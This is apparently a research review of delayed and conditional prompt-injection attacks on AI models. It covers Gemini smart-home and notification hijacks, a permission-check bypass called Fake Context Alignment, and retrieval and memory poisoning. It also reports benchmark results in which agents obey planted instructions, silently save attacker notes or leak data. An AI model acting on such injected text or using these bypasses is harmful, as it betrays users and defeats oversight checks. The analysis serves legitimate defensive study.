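The scenarios rated critical were opening windows, streaming video, stealing emails and spreading a worm. Two of these ratings go beyond what the demonstrations did, because the worm was hypothetical and the email attack sent out only a subject line. The rating for opening windows depends on someone being nearby to take photographs or enter the home.

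The researchers rated 13 scenarios "very likely" and phishing "likely", because the attacks were easy to prepare and relied on common behaviour. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reported that Andy Wen, a Google security director, told Wired that real prompt-injection attacks are "exceedingly rare". Both claims could be true, because the ratings are judgements about how easy an attack would be to carry out, not measured success rates or forecasts of how many people would try it.

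The risk rating for the memory scenario depends heavily on the assessment method. Google had judged Rehberger's attack unlikely. Nassi and colleagues rated the same kind of attack very likely, but gave it their only low overall rating because they expected mainly psychological harm. They considered disinformation, but not a stored instruction that might make Gemini use tools in later sessions.

The researchers also estimated the risk if developers added defences, including stricter separation of agents and a comparison of the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside content. With these defences, they rated every scenario "unlikely" and none above medium risk. They reasoned that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and perhaps months of work.

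### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop its response. In June, Google described several layers of protection for Gemini. It had trained its Gemini 2.5 models on adversarial examples and added classifiers to detect malicious content. Google also removed suspicious links, blocked images from outside addresses, required users to confirm risky actions and notified them about prompt injections (The Hacker News, 2025).

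In a statement that Nassi and colleagues published on their project page for the invitation research, Google said it had extended confirmations to potentially risky operations that involved Workspace data, several applications or the control of devices. An injection could still wait for the user to say "thanks", but Gemini was supposed to ask the user before carrying out the delayed action, such as opening the window.

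Google said it tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, and deployed the protections to all users before the research became public. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", which understates them because the researchers had recorded working attacks on Gemini products that people could use at the time.

Yair's later tests support part of Google's claim. He tried to hide a plain delayed instruction, such as one to open a window when the user said "yes" or "thanks". SafeBreach reports that Gemini refused every time, but doesn't say how many times he tried. Still, he was trying to make the attack work, so his failure is better evidence than Google's own testing.

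### A "yes" to a question the user didn't hear

Yair found another bypass and reported it to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month that *Invitation Is All You Need* appeared. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026, but its report describes what worked in the summer of 2025, before Google's next set of changes.

This time the injected text arrived in a phone notification. On Android, Gemini can read a user's notifications aloud, including messages from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. The feature isn't available on iPhones or the web, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker could reach Gemini through any app that let them make a notification appear on the victim's phone, and didn't need to install anything on it.

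An injection could make Gemini misreport messages even without a tool call. Yair made it announce a fake request from a named contact, such as a manager asking for documents. In another version, the attacker didn't need to know any names, because Gemini attributed the fake message to the first real sender it found in the notifications. A driver listening to Gemini would have little chance to check. Restricting Gemini's tools can't stop this attack, because the user carries out the harmful action.

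To make Gemini call tools as well, Yair had to work out why his plain delayed instructions were failing. He found that Gemini would open a window if the user asked it to, or if an injection made Gemini ask whether the user wanted the window open and the user said "yes". He inferred that a security check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether "yes" made sense as permission.

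Such a check would stop "thanks" from opening a window when nobody had mentioned one. But the injection could also influence Gemini's output, one of the two things the check compared. Yair still had to get a suitable question into the conversation without the user understanding it.

Yair did this in two ways. In the first, Gemini's reply contained a request for permission in a language the user didn't know, followed by a harmless question in English. The user's "yes" to the second question also made sense as an answer to the first. In the second, the permission question was in the text of a link. It appeared on the screen, but the voice assistant didn't read it aloud, so a driver would hear only a harmless question. Yair also combined the two, and called the method Fake Context Alignment.

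A voice assistant makes this easier because it opens the microphone automatically after asking a question. The method also makes imperative and conditional injections harder to tell apart, because an attacker can order Gemini to ask a question immediately, without writing "if" or "when", and the action still depends on the user's next reply.

With this false permission, Yair could again control devices in the home and open web pages. He could also start Zoom and stream the user's video, despite a check on web addresses that Google had added since the earlier research. Gemini now refused to open addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service classed as unsafe or didn't recognise. Yair used a domain classed as safe and had it redirect to Zoom, and Gemini followed the redirect without asking again. In the demonstration, he set the test phone to send requests for SafeBreach's domain to a local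 server, so the real SafeBreach website never redirected anyone to Zoom.

The false permission also worked on Gemini's long-term features. Yair made Gemini remember the user's name as "Danny" and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages at 8 pm. The memory belonged to the user's account, so it could affect Gemini on other devices.

According to SafeBreach, the earlier invitation attacks had failed to save memories or create scheduled tasks, and Yair suspected that Google applied a stricter check to those features. The 2025 paper gave a different reason for not demonstrating a memory attack: Rehberger had already done so. Neither account establishes why Rehberger succeeded and the team failed, but possible reasons include a change by Google, a different version of Gemini or different wording.

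### What Google has and has not confirmed

SafeBreach says Google treated the report as a high priority and confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped both the notification injections and the delayed tool calls. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* also dates the fix to mid-November, but neither it nor The Hacker News quotes a separate statement from Google.

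The Hacker News adds that Google made the fix on its own servers, so users didn't have to update an app, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Users who don't want Gemini to read their notifications can disconnect its Utilities app or turn off the notification permission on Android.

Yair inferred how the security check worked by testing Gemini without access to its code, and neither news article reports that Google confirmed how it worked. His results fit a separate program that compares the question with the reply, but they would also fit a model trained to act only when the conversation seemed to contain permission.

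It is also unclear whether Google changed how Gemini interprets a "yes". SafeBreach describes a fix to the classifier, which is meant to catch malicious text before Gemini acts on it. That fix could block Yair's notifications without changing the later check, so an injection that the classifier missed might still be able to use the same false permission.

Yair's bypass also casts doubt on the earlier estimate that defences would make these attacks unlikely. He found it by trial and error, and SafeBreach mentions no specialised hardware or inside knowledge. The bypass shows that someone could defeat a substantial set of protections with less effort than the researchers had assumed. It doesn't disprove their estimate, because Google may not have deployed the exact combination of defences they assessed.

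Google has since written that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company can solve once and move on from. The November fix didn't end the problem for Google's assistants either. In a September 2026 preprint, Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Google Assistant among other products and report successful conditional injections.

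## Retrieval as the trigger: document stores and browser agents with memory

In the Gemini attacks, the planted sentence stayed in the conversation until the user replied. Many assistants also draw on a store that is far too large to fit in the context, such as a company's documents, a mailbox or an agent's record of past tasks. For each request, software copies a few items from the store into the context. An instruction hidden in a stored item does nothing until somebody makes a request that causes the software to retrieve that item.

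### How a text gets from the store into the context

This arrangement, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), combines a retriever, which selects text, with a language model that writes the answer. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. The software cuts the documents into passages of a fixed length.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.
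3. When a user asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too.
4. The software compares the question's vector with those of the passages and puts the closest few, often five, into the context along with the question.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) / (|E(q)| × |E(p)|)

Here E(q) and E(p) are the vectors of the question and the passage, and the result lies between −1 and 1. If the software takes the top five passages, a passage is included when fewer than five others score higher.

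Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a document about travel expenses. The instruction may be a plain order with no "if" in it, which makes it an imperative injection, and a filter that looks for conditional wording would miss it. But the assistant only reads it when somebody asks a question close enough to travel expenses. In practice, the retriever applies this condition, so the language model doesn't have to interpret it or wait until it is met.

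Retrieval is a less exact condition than one written in words because it depends on how the passage ranks against others in the store. The same passage might be retrieved from a small store but rank below better matches in a large one, and the attacker usually can't see what else the store contains. The attacker can also write a condition into the text, so that the query has to retrieve the passage and the written condition has to hold.

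### Two attacks from 2024

Chaudhari and colleagues wanted a passage that would come up only when the user's question contained a chosen word, such as "iphone" or "LeBron James". Their passage had a string of tokens to attract the retriever, a command for the language model and, where the model resisted, another string to weaken its refusals. To find the first string, they took a set of ordinary questions, added the trigger word to a copy of each, and searched for tokens that made this quantity as small as possible:

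L = average of [sim(passage, question) − sim(passage, question + trigger)]

A low value means the passage is far from the ordinary questions and close to the same questions with the trigger added. The search was necessary because repeating the trigger word in the passage never got it into the top results.

They added one such passage to a collection of more than eight million. Depending on the trigger, the retriever failed to return it for 0% to 10.7% of the test questions. Four small open models then gave a negative opinion in 80% to 96% of cases when the attacker wanted one, and refused to answer in 67% to 100% of cases when the attacker wanted a refusal. The refusal figures overstate the attack's effect, because some of the models often refused without it. Gemma-7B declined 57% of the questions about Spotify with no attack and 67% with it. When Llama 3 had an email tool, the passage made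 it send an unrequested email in up to 64% of cases.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up examples of earlier tasks before they act. Each example pairs a request with a solution. The attacker adds a few examples with harmful solutions, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent, and puts the same short optimised string in each example's request. When a user's request contains that string, the agent retrieves the harmful examples and tends to imitate them.

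The driving agent's store held 20 poisoned examples among 23,000 (0.09%), a question-answering agent's held four among 10,000 (0.04%), and a health-records agent's held two among about 700 (nearly 0.3%). The last share is higher than the abstract's figure of below 0.1%. The abstract also gives an average success rate above 80%, but this matches the retrieval rate of 81.2%. The whole attack, from the request to the final harm, succeeded 62.6% of the time on average.

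Even the 62.6% figure may be too high. In one test with Llama 3, the health-records agent took the attacker's action in 7.7% of the cases in which it had retrieved the poisoned examples, yet Chen and colleagues count the final harm in 68.9% of all cases. The same agent got only about a third of its tasks right with no attack, so the 68.9% may include ordinary failures.

Both attacks rely on strong assumptions. AgentPoison requires the attacker to write directly into the agent's store, and the user's request has to contain a string that few people would type by chance. Phantom's triggers are everyday words, and a single document in a folder or on a website is enough. But both teams designed their strings with full access to an open retriever, though AgentPoison's strings also worked on other embedding models, including one from OpenAI that the team could only query.

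Chaudhari and colleagues tried their attack on NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a product that answers questions from files on the user's own computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, but when a question mentioned the trigger, ChatRTX still retrieved a document built for a different retriever and followed the document's command. They give examples but no success rate.

### Plain instructions don't come up by themselves

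Many later tests of indirect prompt injection skipped the retrieval step. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) give examples, such as a test that puts the malicious text in the latest email and has the user ask about the latest email. To test the retrieval step, they added ordinary injected text to 11 standard document collections and ran natural questions against them. The retriever never returned the injected text, because legitimate documents always matched the questions better.

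They then put a short string, built for one question, in front of the instruction. Their program draws a batch of random strings, measures how close each one brings the whole text to the question, keeps the best scorers, and draws the next batch from tokens that were common among them. The program needs only the vectors that an embedding service returns to any customer, and running it with OpenAI's models costs as little as $0.21 per question. Strings of as few as ten tokens got the text into the top results almost every time, across all 11 collections and eight embedding models.

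In a full test, a user asked an email assistant to summarize messages on a common topic, and the mailbox held many real messages about it. In more than 80% of trials, one malicious email made GPT-4o run a script that sent out SSH keys, which are login credentials for other computers. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well refuse more often, but the retrieval result doesn't depend on the language model, so it should hold for newer models too.

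Retrieval therefore does little to stop a prepared attacker who can guess both the question and the embedding model, though it does stop a careless one. Guessing is plausible for a question that many employees ask, such as how to claim travel expenses, but much harder for one that a single person asks once.

### Memories that a model rewrites

An agent's memory differs from a document store because the agent's own software writes it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) formally describes a cycle in which the agent retrieves memories from earlier sessions before each new session, and the memory system updates the store after the session with what happened. An attacker who controls one tool result, such as a web page, can therefore get text into memory without any access to the store itself.

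The update may copy the session word for word, or a model may extract a few facts and rewrite them. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They gave personal, medical and financial agents 2,000 harmless entries each and tried to add one poisoned entry through conversation alone. They used their own attack and a version of AgentPoison adapted to this setting. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three agents.

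| Kind of store | AgentPoison | MemPoison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-for-word storage | 43–72% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem, which writes linked notes | 6–31% | 89–90% |
| LangMem, which extracts structured facts | 0–2% | 77–83% |
| Mem0, which extracts and updates facts | 0–2% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison fails on the rewriting systems mainly because its trigger string is unrelated to the rest of the text, not because of security measures. The model that writes the memory may drop the string as noise, store it as a separate entry, or reword it until it no longer matches the user's request. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence in which the trigger and the false claim depend on each other. They also made the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because summarizing models tend to copy names unchanged. Without the connecting sentence, the same trigger had a success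 rate of zero on LangMem and Mem0.

The rewriting also defeated MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary queries to the agent. Wang and colleagues found that it succeeded between 1% and 14% of the time with LangMem and Mem0. MINJA's inventors had claimed over 95% success at storing the poisoned records and over 70% for the whole attack on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that they tested it largely in idealized settings.

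Wang and colleagues' own attack still needs the trigger to appear in a later request. Users are unlikely to type an invented name, so the paper suggests hiding it in another page or email that the user later asks the agent to read, which means the attacker has to reach the same person twice.

### From a shop to a forum

A browser agent opens pages, clicks and types on a user's behalf. It may keep records of past tasks, called trajectories, that include every page it saw and every action it took, and use them as examples for new tasks. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* how such a record can carry an instruction from one website to another. They call the attack eTAMP (environment-injected trajectory-based agent memory poisoning).

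In one example, a dishonest seller hides an instruction in the product page for a game-controller skin. A user asks the agent to buy the cheapest controller skin with a Batman design. The agent looks at the seller's page among others, completes the purchase normally and saves the trajectory, including the hidden text. Days later, the user asks it to find good games on Reddit. The memory system retrieves the shopping trajectory because it also concerns games, and the agent posts an unrequested favourable review of the seller's product.

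The attacker in this threat model can post text wherever an ordinary seller or forum member can, and knows generally how browser agents work and what tasks people give them. The attacker can't see or change the agent's memory, model or system prompt, and doesn't know what the user will ask or when.

Each hidden instruction has a phrase to make it seem important, a condition and an action. The condition refers to the address of the page that the agent is on, so the agent is meant to ignore the instruction while still on the shop's site. Retrieval puts the instruction back into the context, and the address is a second condition that determines when the agent should act. In tests with four models, the agent acted too early in at most two of about 280 tasks.

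The delay could also help the attack get around permission limits. A cautious system might let the agent use only the site that the current task needs. An order to post on Reddit would then fail during the shopping task, but once the user asks for something on Reddit, the agent has permission to use that site. Zou and colleagues argue that such limits therefore can't stop the attack, though they didn't test any.

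### What the browser agents did

The tests used WebArena and VisualWebArena, which provide working copies of a shop, a Reddit-like forum and a classified ads site. Zou and colleagues made about 280 pairs of tasks, each with an early task on one site and a later task on another. Of these, 84 went from the forum to the classified ads, 93 from the forum to the shop, and just over 100 from the shop to the forum. The attack succeeded if the agent opened a web address that started an express purchase or posted a five-star review, depending on the site.

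The instruction had three versions. The plain version told the agent to act as soon as it was about to do anything on the target site. The authority version was disguised as a system message about recovering a lost session. The frustration version told the agent to act if it was on the target site and struggling, for example because clicks had no effect.

To make agents struggle, Zou and colleagues built a program called Chaos Monkey, named after a Netflix tool that causes failures to test whether systems keep working. Their program dropped each click with 40% probability, reversed every scroll and scrambled all typed text. The later task was still possible but much harder, so they raised the agent's step limit from 15 to 37. They ran the frustration version with and without Chaos Monkey, and the other two versions without it.

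| Model | Normal tasks completed | Plain | Authority | Frustration | Frustration with Chaos Monkey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.0% | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 17.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.6% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
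| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Zou and colleagues stress that more capable models aren't more secure, citing GPT-5.2 as their main example. But Qwen3.5-122B completed just as many normal tasks, and the authority version of the attack never worked on it, so browsing skill doesn't predict much about security in either direction. Even the best agent completed only 17% of its tasks. The two most resistant models extracted the malicious address from the record at least 98.9% of the time when asked, so they hadn't simply overlooked the instruction.

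With Chaos Monkey, GPT-5-mini's rate rose about ninefold. Zou and colleagues conclude that agents under stress are more susceptible to manipulation, but their comparison doesn't isolate stress. The frustration version tells the agent to act if it is struggling, which was presumably false most of the time in the normal runs, and Chaos Monkey made it true. An equally obedient agent would therefore have acted more often with Chaos Monkey. GPT-5-mini also had more opportunities to act, because it took 17.7 steps on average instead of 7.7, and acting at any step counted as a success.

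There is some evidence that a true condition doesn't fully explain the 32.5% rate. The plain version's condition held almost every time the agent did anything on the target site, and GPT-5-mini still followed the instruction only 4.6% of the time. But the two versions are worded differently, and running the plain version under Chaos Monkey would have tested the stress explanation better.

The attack's success also depended heavily on its direction. Under Chaos Monkey, GPT-5-mini posted the unwanted review in 53.4% of the pairs that went from the shop to the forum, but made unwanted purchases far less often (26.9% in the shop and 13.1% on the classified-ads site). Zou and colleagues suggest that agents see a review as less serious than spending money. This can't be a general rule, because GPT-5.2 made purchases in just over 30% of pairs and posted reviews in only 9.5%.

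### What the browser test assumes

*MemVenom* (2026), a study of web agents whose memory includes images, divides the attacker's problem into two parts. The agent has to recall the malicious memory, and the memory then has to outweigh everything else that influences the agent's next action. The eTAMP figures measure only the second part.

For each later task, Zou and colleagues used embeddings to find the early tasks that involved the most similar products or posts. They then inserted the poisoned trajectory into the agent's context as earlier conversation, without running a retrieval system. The closest match in a set of test tasks might not be the closest match in a real user's memory, which could hold hundreds of other records about games. Chang and colleagues found that plain injected text was never retrieved, but that doesn't settle whether a poisoned trajectory would be, because its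 instruction is part of a long record about a relevant subject and doesn't have to match the request by itself.

The main figures also apply only when the agent has seen the malicious page. When Zou and colleagues let agents browse freely, the agents saw it in 58.5% to 77.7% of the early tasks. As a result, GPT-OSS-120B's rate for the plain version fell from 19.5% to 13.5%.

The 32.5% is therefore how often one model acted on an instruction already in its context, in a deliberately broken environment. Someone who shops near a malicious listing would be less likely than that to end up posting a fake review, but the experiment doesn't show how much less likely.

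### A false fact about the user

An attacker can avoid depending on full records by getting the assistant to save a short memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested documents that make an assistant store something false about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The document contains an instruction to save this immediately, much like the prompts Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, but the saved memory has no effect until the user exports a file.

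The attacker controls only a document, web page, email or code repository that the user gives to the assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues had one language model write reusable templates for the hidden text, while another reviewed the failures and suggested improvements. They could also reword the false memory to bring it closer to questions the user might ask later. This is similar to Chang and colleagues' approach, but it uses readable language.

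The researchers measured three stages separately. They tested storage with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In 500 of these, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a supposed preference or belief. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as running code or handling files. For the later stages, they placed 400 of the false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The action tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

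The table gives storage rates for assistants that write their own memories. The two right-hand columns show how often the model, given a related request, acted on a false memory already in its context.

| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, action | Acted on, conversation | Acted on, action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
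| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

In between comes retrieval. In the main tests, a separate model chose which memories to show the assistant. It chose the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it did so for 3% to 8% of the conversation memories and 13% to 18% of the action memories. (The introduction to *Hidden in Memory* gives 60% to 89% as a retrieval rate, but the results show that this is how often models acted on the action memories.)

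Relevance also mattered after retrieval. When the request was unrelated, the models acted on at most 6% of the conversation memories and 17% of the action memories, even though the memories were in the context. The language model can therefore apply much the same condition as the retriever, by ignoring memories that seem irrelevant to the request. Pulipaka and colleagues think the most effective false memories look like useful background for the task, because the model can follow one and still appear to do what the user asked.

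They also estimated how often the whole attack succeeded, again with a separate model choosing which memories to show. For related requests, it succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation tests and 3.0% to 66.0% of the action tests, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of the action memories, often because it explicitly refused. But it acted on 60% of those that researchers put into its context, so it mostly resisted at the storage step. Whether a model stores a memory also depends on the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a setup that imitated ChatGPT's, and less when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it document formats and memory tools like those of Claude or Gemini.

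Finally, Pulipaka and colleagues took some of the attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and tried them on the real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because the attacks were selected this way, these aren't ordinary success rates, which explains how Claude could do so badly. The trials show that the products would store such memories, but not how often they would later act on them.

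### How closely products match these tests

When memory is short, the test setup matches real products fairly well. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT puts all of a user's stored memories into the context, so a false memory is present in every later session, and only the model's judgement of relevance keeps it from affecting the response. They compare their model-based selection to Claude's summaries of past conversations, and their similarity search to Mem0, which developers can add to their own agents. Deciding what an assistant may save is a separate problem, and the tests included no special check on this except when Pulipaka and colleagues were testing a defence.

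The assumption that agents store full trajectories is weaker. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that many deployed systems summarize their records, and they leave open whether a hidden instruction would survive that. The MemPoison results suggest that malicious text can survive summarizing if the attacker writes it with that in mind, but Wang and colleagues tested false claims tied to an invented name, not instructions on a shopping page. Some browser agents have no such memory. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) notes that each session of Agent-E, a web-browsing agent, is independent of earlier ones.

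Researchers disagree about whether an attacker and a victim would realistically share an agent's memory. Zou and colleagues call this unrealistic because users normally have their own. Wang and colleagues point to Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, which serves everyone in a channel and builds up context from all of them. *Context manipulation attacks* describes a similar case in ElizaOS, a cryptocurrency agent, where researchers poisoned a shared conversation history that the agent then retrieved for other users. The objection is therefore reasonable for a personal browser assistant but not for an assistant shared by a team.

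An attacker who wants to optimise text for a retriever also has to know, or guess, which embedding model it uses. Wang and colleagues argue that this is often possible because popular tools for private document search, such as AnythingLLM and PrivateGPT, use open models that anyone can download. Companies that rent an embedding model from OpenAI are also exposed, since the attacker can rent the same one.

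## The Sleeper Attack benchmark: history, memory and skills compared

An attacker's text can wait in several places inside an agent, but most experiments test only one. Li and colleagues compared the conversation history, a memory of saved notes, and skill files. A skill file is a written guide that an agent reads before using a tool and can add to as it works.

Across seven models, a direct order to do something harmful worked 8.8% of the time on average. An instruction planted for later worked 27.0% of the time from the conversation history, 32.4% from memory and 39.2% from skill files. The wording of the attack and the agent's own instructions also differed between the three places, so these rates don't reliably rank the places by danger.

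### A harmless turn, then a harmful one

Li and colleagues call each turn an interaction, and they define a Sleeper Attack by what happens in two of them:

Planting: U(h<sub>t</sub>) = 0, and s<sub>t+1</sub> = f(s<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>)

Activation: U(h<sub>t+k</sub>) = 1

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the record of interaction t, including the attacker's text, and s<sub>t</sub> is the agent's persistent state at that point. The function f is whatever updates the state afterwards, such as saving a note. U is 1 if an interaction is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. In words, the agent reads the attacker's text and does no harm in that turn, but the text gets into its state. One or more turns later, a harmless request from the user leads to harm.

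The zero is debatable for memory and skill files. Li and colleagues count an interaction as unsafe if the agent departs from the user's task. To get into memory or a skill file, their planted text includes an instruction to save a note immediately and not mention it. The user never asked for the note, so an agent that saves it has arguably departed from the task already, but the scoring counts only the final harm.

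Szczepaniak and colleagues define an explosive prompt more strictly, requiring that the agent's tool calls not change during the planting turn. Only the attacks through the conversation history could meet that requirement. The distinction is useful to a defender because an unrequested save appears in the log of tool calls.

### How the tests worked

The benchmark has 474 cases in four versions each, or 1,896 instances. In one version, the attacker's text orders the harmful action directly. The other three delay the action, and each stores the text in a different place: the history, memory or a skill file. In about two-thirds of the cases the attacker wants something done, such as an unauthorised payment or an account takeover, and in the rest the goal is to get data.

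A memory test usually takes two turns. In the first, the user makes an ordinary request that leads the agent to call a tool. The tool's result contains the attacker's instruction to save a note. In the second turn, the user asks for something harmless. The agent reads its notes, finds what looks like an unfinished request and may carry it out. In one example, the agent looks up scheduled actions in Twilio, a service for automated calls and texts, and then emails the attacker.

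The skill tests follow the same pattern, but the note goes into a skill file. The agents had 21 broad skill files, one for each category of tools, and 309 narrow ones for individual tools. The attacker's note went into a broad file, which the agent was supposed to read before using any tool in that category. The history tests need no saving step because the text stays in the conversation.

The benchmark took its tools from ToolEmu, an environment of 330 imitation tools. A language model (DeepSeek-v3.2) generated the tools' results, so no real accounts were involved.

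Li and colleagues found language models too unreliable to judge whole runs, so they used a program to check each log against a fixed rule. In the Twilio example, the log must contain the save, the later reading of memory, the lookup and the email, in that order, with the email sent to the attacker's address. If any part is missing, the attack counts as a failure. Language models drafted and reviewed the rules but did not check runs against them.

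These rules may miss some harm. In the privacy cases with an instruction planted in memory, the agents completed an outgoing action, usually an email, in 50.9% of runs, but met the whole rule in only 28.8%. When they acted without meeting the whole rule, they may have sent the wrong data, used another address or skipped a step, so it isn't clear how many of those actions leaked anything.

### Planted instructions

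Latent Instruction Planting, as Li and colleagues call it, is the strategy closest to an ordinary conditional trigger injection. The attacker plants a complete instruction for the agent to carry out later. The table gives the attack success rate for each model over 162 cases per column.

| Model | Direct order | History | Memory | Skill files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.1% | 37.7% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
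| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 74.1% | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.2% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7% | 13.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1% | 13.0% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

A test that used only direct orders would have predicted the other results poorly. Gemini-3.1-Pro obeyed a direct order in 6.2% of cases, far less often than Gemini-3-Flash. But when the instruction was in a skill file, Gemini-3.1-Pro obeyed more often than Gemini-3-Flash and had the highest rate in the table. It obeyed much less often when the instruction was in the history.

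GPT-5.4 never carried out an instruction from the history, so delaying the instruction worked less well than giving it directly. But about a third of the attacks through memory and skill files succeeded against it. Llama-3.3-70B showed nearly the opposite pattern, with a high success rate for attacks through the history and no successes through skill files.

Li and colleagues suggest that some models treat a skill file as authoritative once they have read it, and that agents often fail to connect a later action with the outside text that caused it. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test them because it records only what the agents did.

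A low rate can also mean that a model is bad at using memory or skill files. Li and colleagues ran the attacks on four sizes of an open model, Qwen3. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, followed no instructions planted in memory and followed one from a skill file only once. It still followed 27.2% of those planted in the history, so it wasn't generally good at resisting. The largest, with 32 billion, followed 11.7% of those in memory, 9.9% in skill files and 52.5% in the history. Li and colleagues suspect that the small models often failed to save or apply the notes. That might also explain Llama's zero.

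### Missing details and false facts

The attacker often won't know a detail the payload requires, such as an account number or a file's location. In the strategy Li and colleagues call Proactive Information Elicitation, the planted instruction leaves such details out and tells the agent to ask the user for them first, giving a plausible reason. The user may well answer, because the question comes from their own assistant.

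Persistent Information Corruption replaces a stored fact. Suppose an agent keeps a user's usual payment account on file, and a malicious tool result makes it replace the account number with the attacker's. When the user asks it weeks later to pay into "my saved account", the agent follows the request and the money goes to the attacker.

This last strategy uses an imperative injection rather than a conditional instruction. The planted text orders the agent to change a value immediately, and no instruction remains once the agent has obeyed. The user's request activates the false value roughly as a question activates a poisoned document by retrieving it.

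Averaged over the seven models, the success rates were:

| What the attacker plants | Direct | History | Memory | Skill files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A complete instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction with details missing | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Leaving out details hardly reduced the success of the delayed attacks, but the simulated user made the missing details easy to collect. Its prompt told it to cooperate, and unless it explicitly refused, the software supplied the correct value for whatever the agent asked about. The agents collected every missing detail in 50.9% of the delayed runs, and the attack succeeded in 62.4% of those. Real users might refuse, misunderstand the question or wonder why the agent was asking.

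The 0.5% figure for direct orders probably makes the contrast look larger than it was. When agents in the privacy cases received an incomplete order directly, they completed an outgoing action in 6.2% of runs but satisfied the full rule in only 0.2%. According to Li and colleagues, the few successes occurred when an agent guessed a suitable value from the injected text.

False facts were the most effective overall, and they changed the ranking of the three places, putting the history first and memory last. Gemini-3.1-Pro used the false value from a skill file in every case. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 63.3% for skill files, 51.3% for the history and 14.0% for memory. These figures are evidence that agents trust stored information, but they are little evidence of whether a model will obey a conditional instruction.

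The tests also made the false value hard for the agents to avoid. Each later request omitted exactly one detail and described it as saved, preferred or on file, so the agent had to look it up. A user who gave the full account number would not have triggered the attack.

GPT-5.4's 14.0% isn't directly comparable with the results of Pulipaka and colleagues, who found that retrieved false memories led to the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The runs behind the 14.0% include those in which the agent never saved or looked up the false value. The two teams also used different hidden texts, memory tools and tasks.

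### After a failed attempt

An attack that fails once may still leave something in the agent's saved notes or skill files. When the attacker planted a complete instruction, the agent called the note-saving tool in 84.1% of the memory runs but took the attacker's action in only 32.4%. In 51.8% of the memory runs, the agent saved a note but the harm had not happened. The corresponding figure for skill files was 42.2%.

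This count includes every call to the saving tool, whatever the agent wrote. The agents' standing instructions also told them to save useful information, so some of the notes may have been harmless.

To test whether the saved notes were still dangerous, Li and colleagues used runs in which Qwen3.5-Plus had stored the attacker's content but had not acted on it. They gave the agent the trigger again in a new session, without the earlier conversation. The table shows the share of successful writes that led to harm in the original session and after both attempts.

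| What the attacker plants | Where | Original session | After a new session as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A complete instruction | Memory | 41.0% | 85.6% |
| | Skill file | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| An instruction with details missing | Memory | 29.1% | 41.1% |
| | Skill file | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| A false fact | Memory | 60.7% | 94.3% |
| | Skill file | 91.7% | 93.6% |

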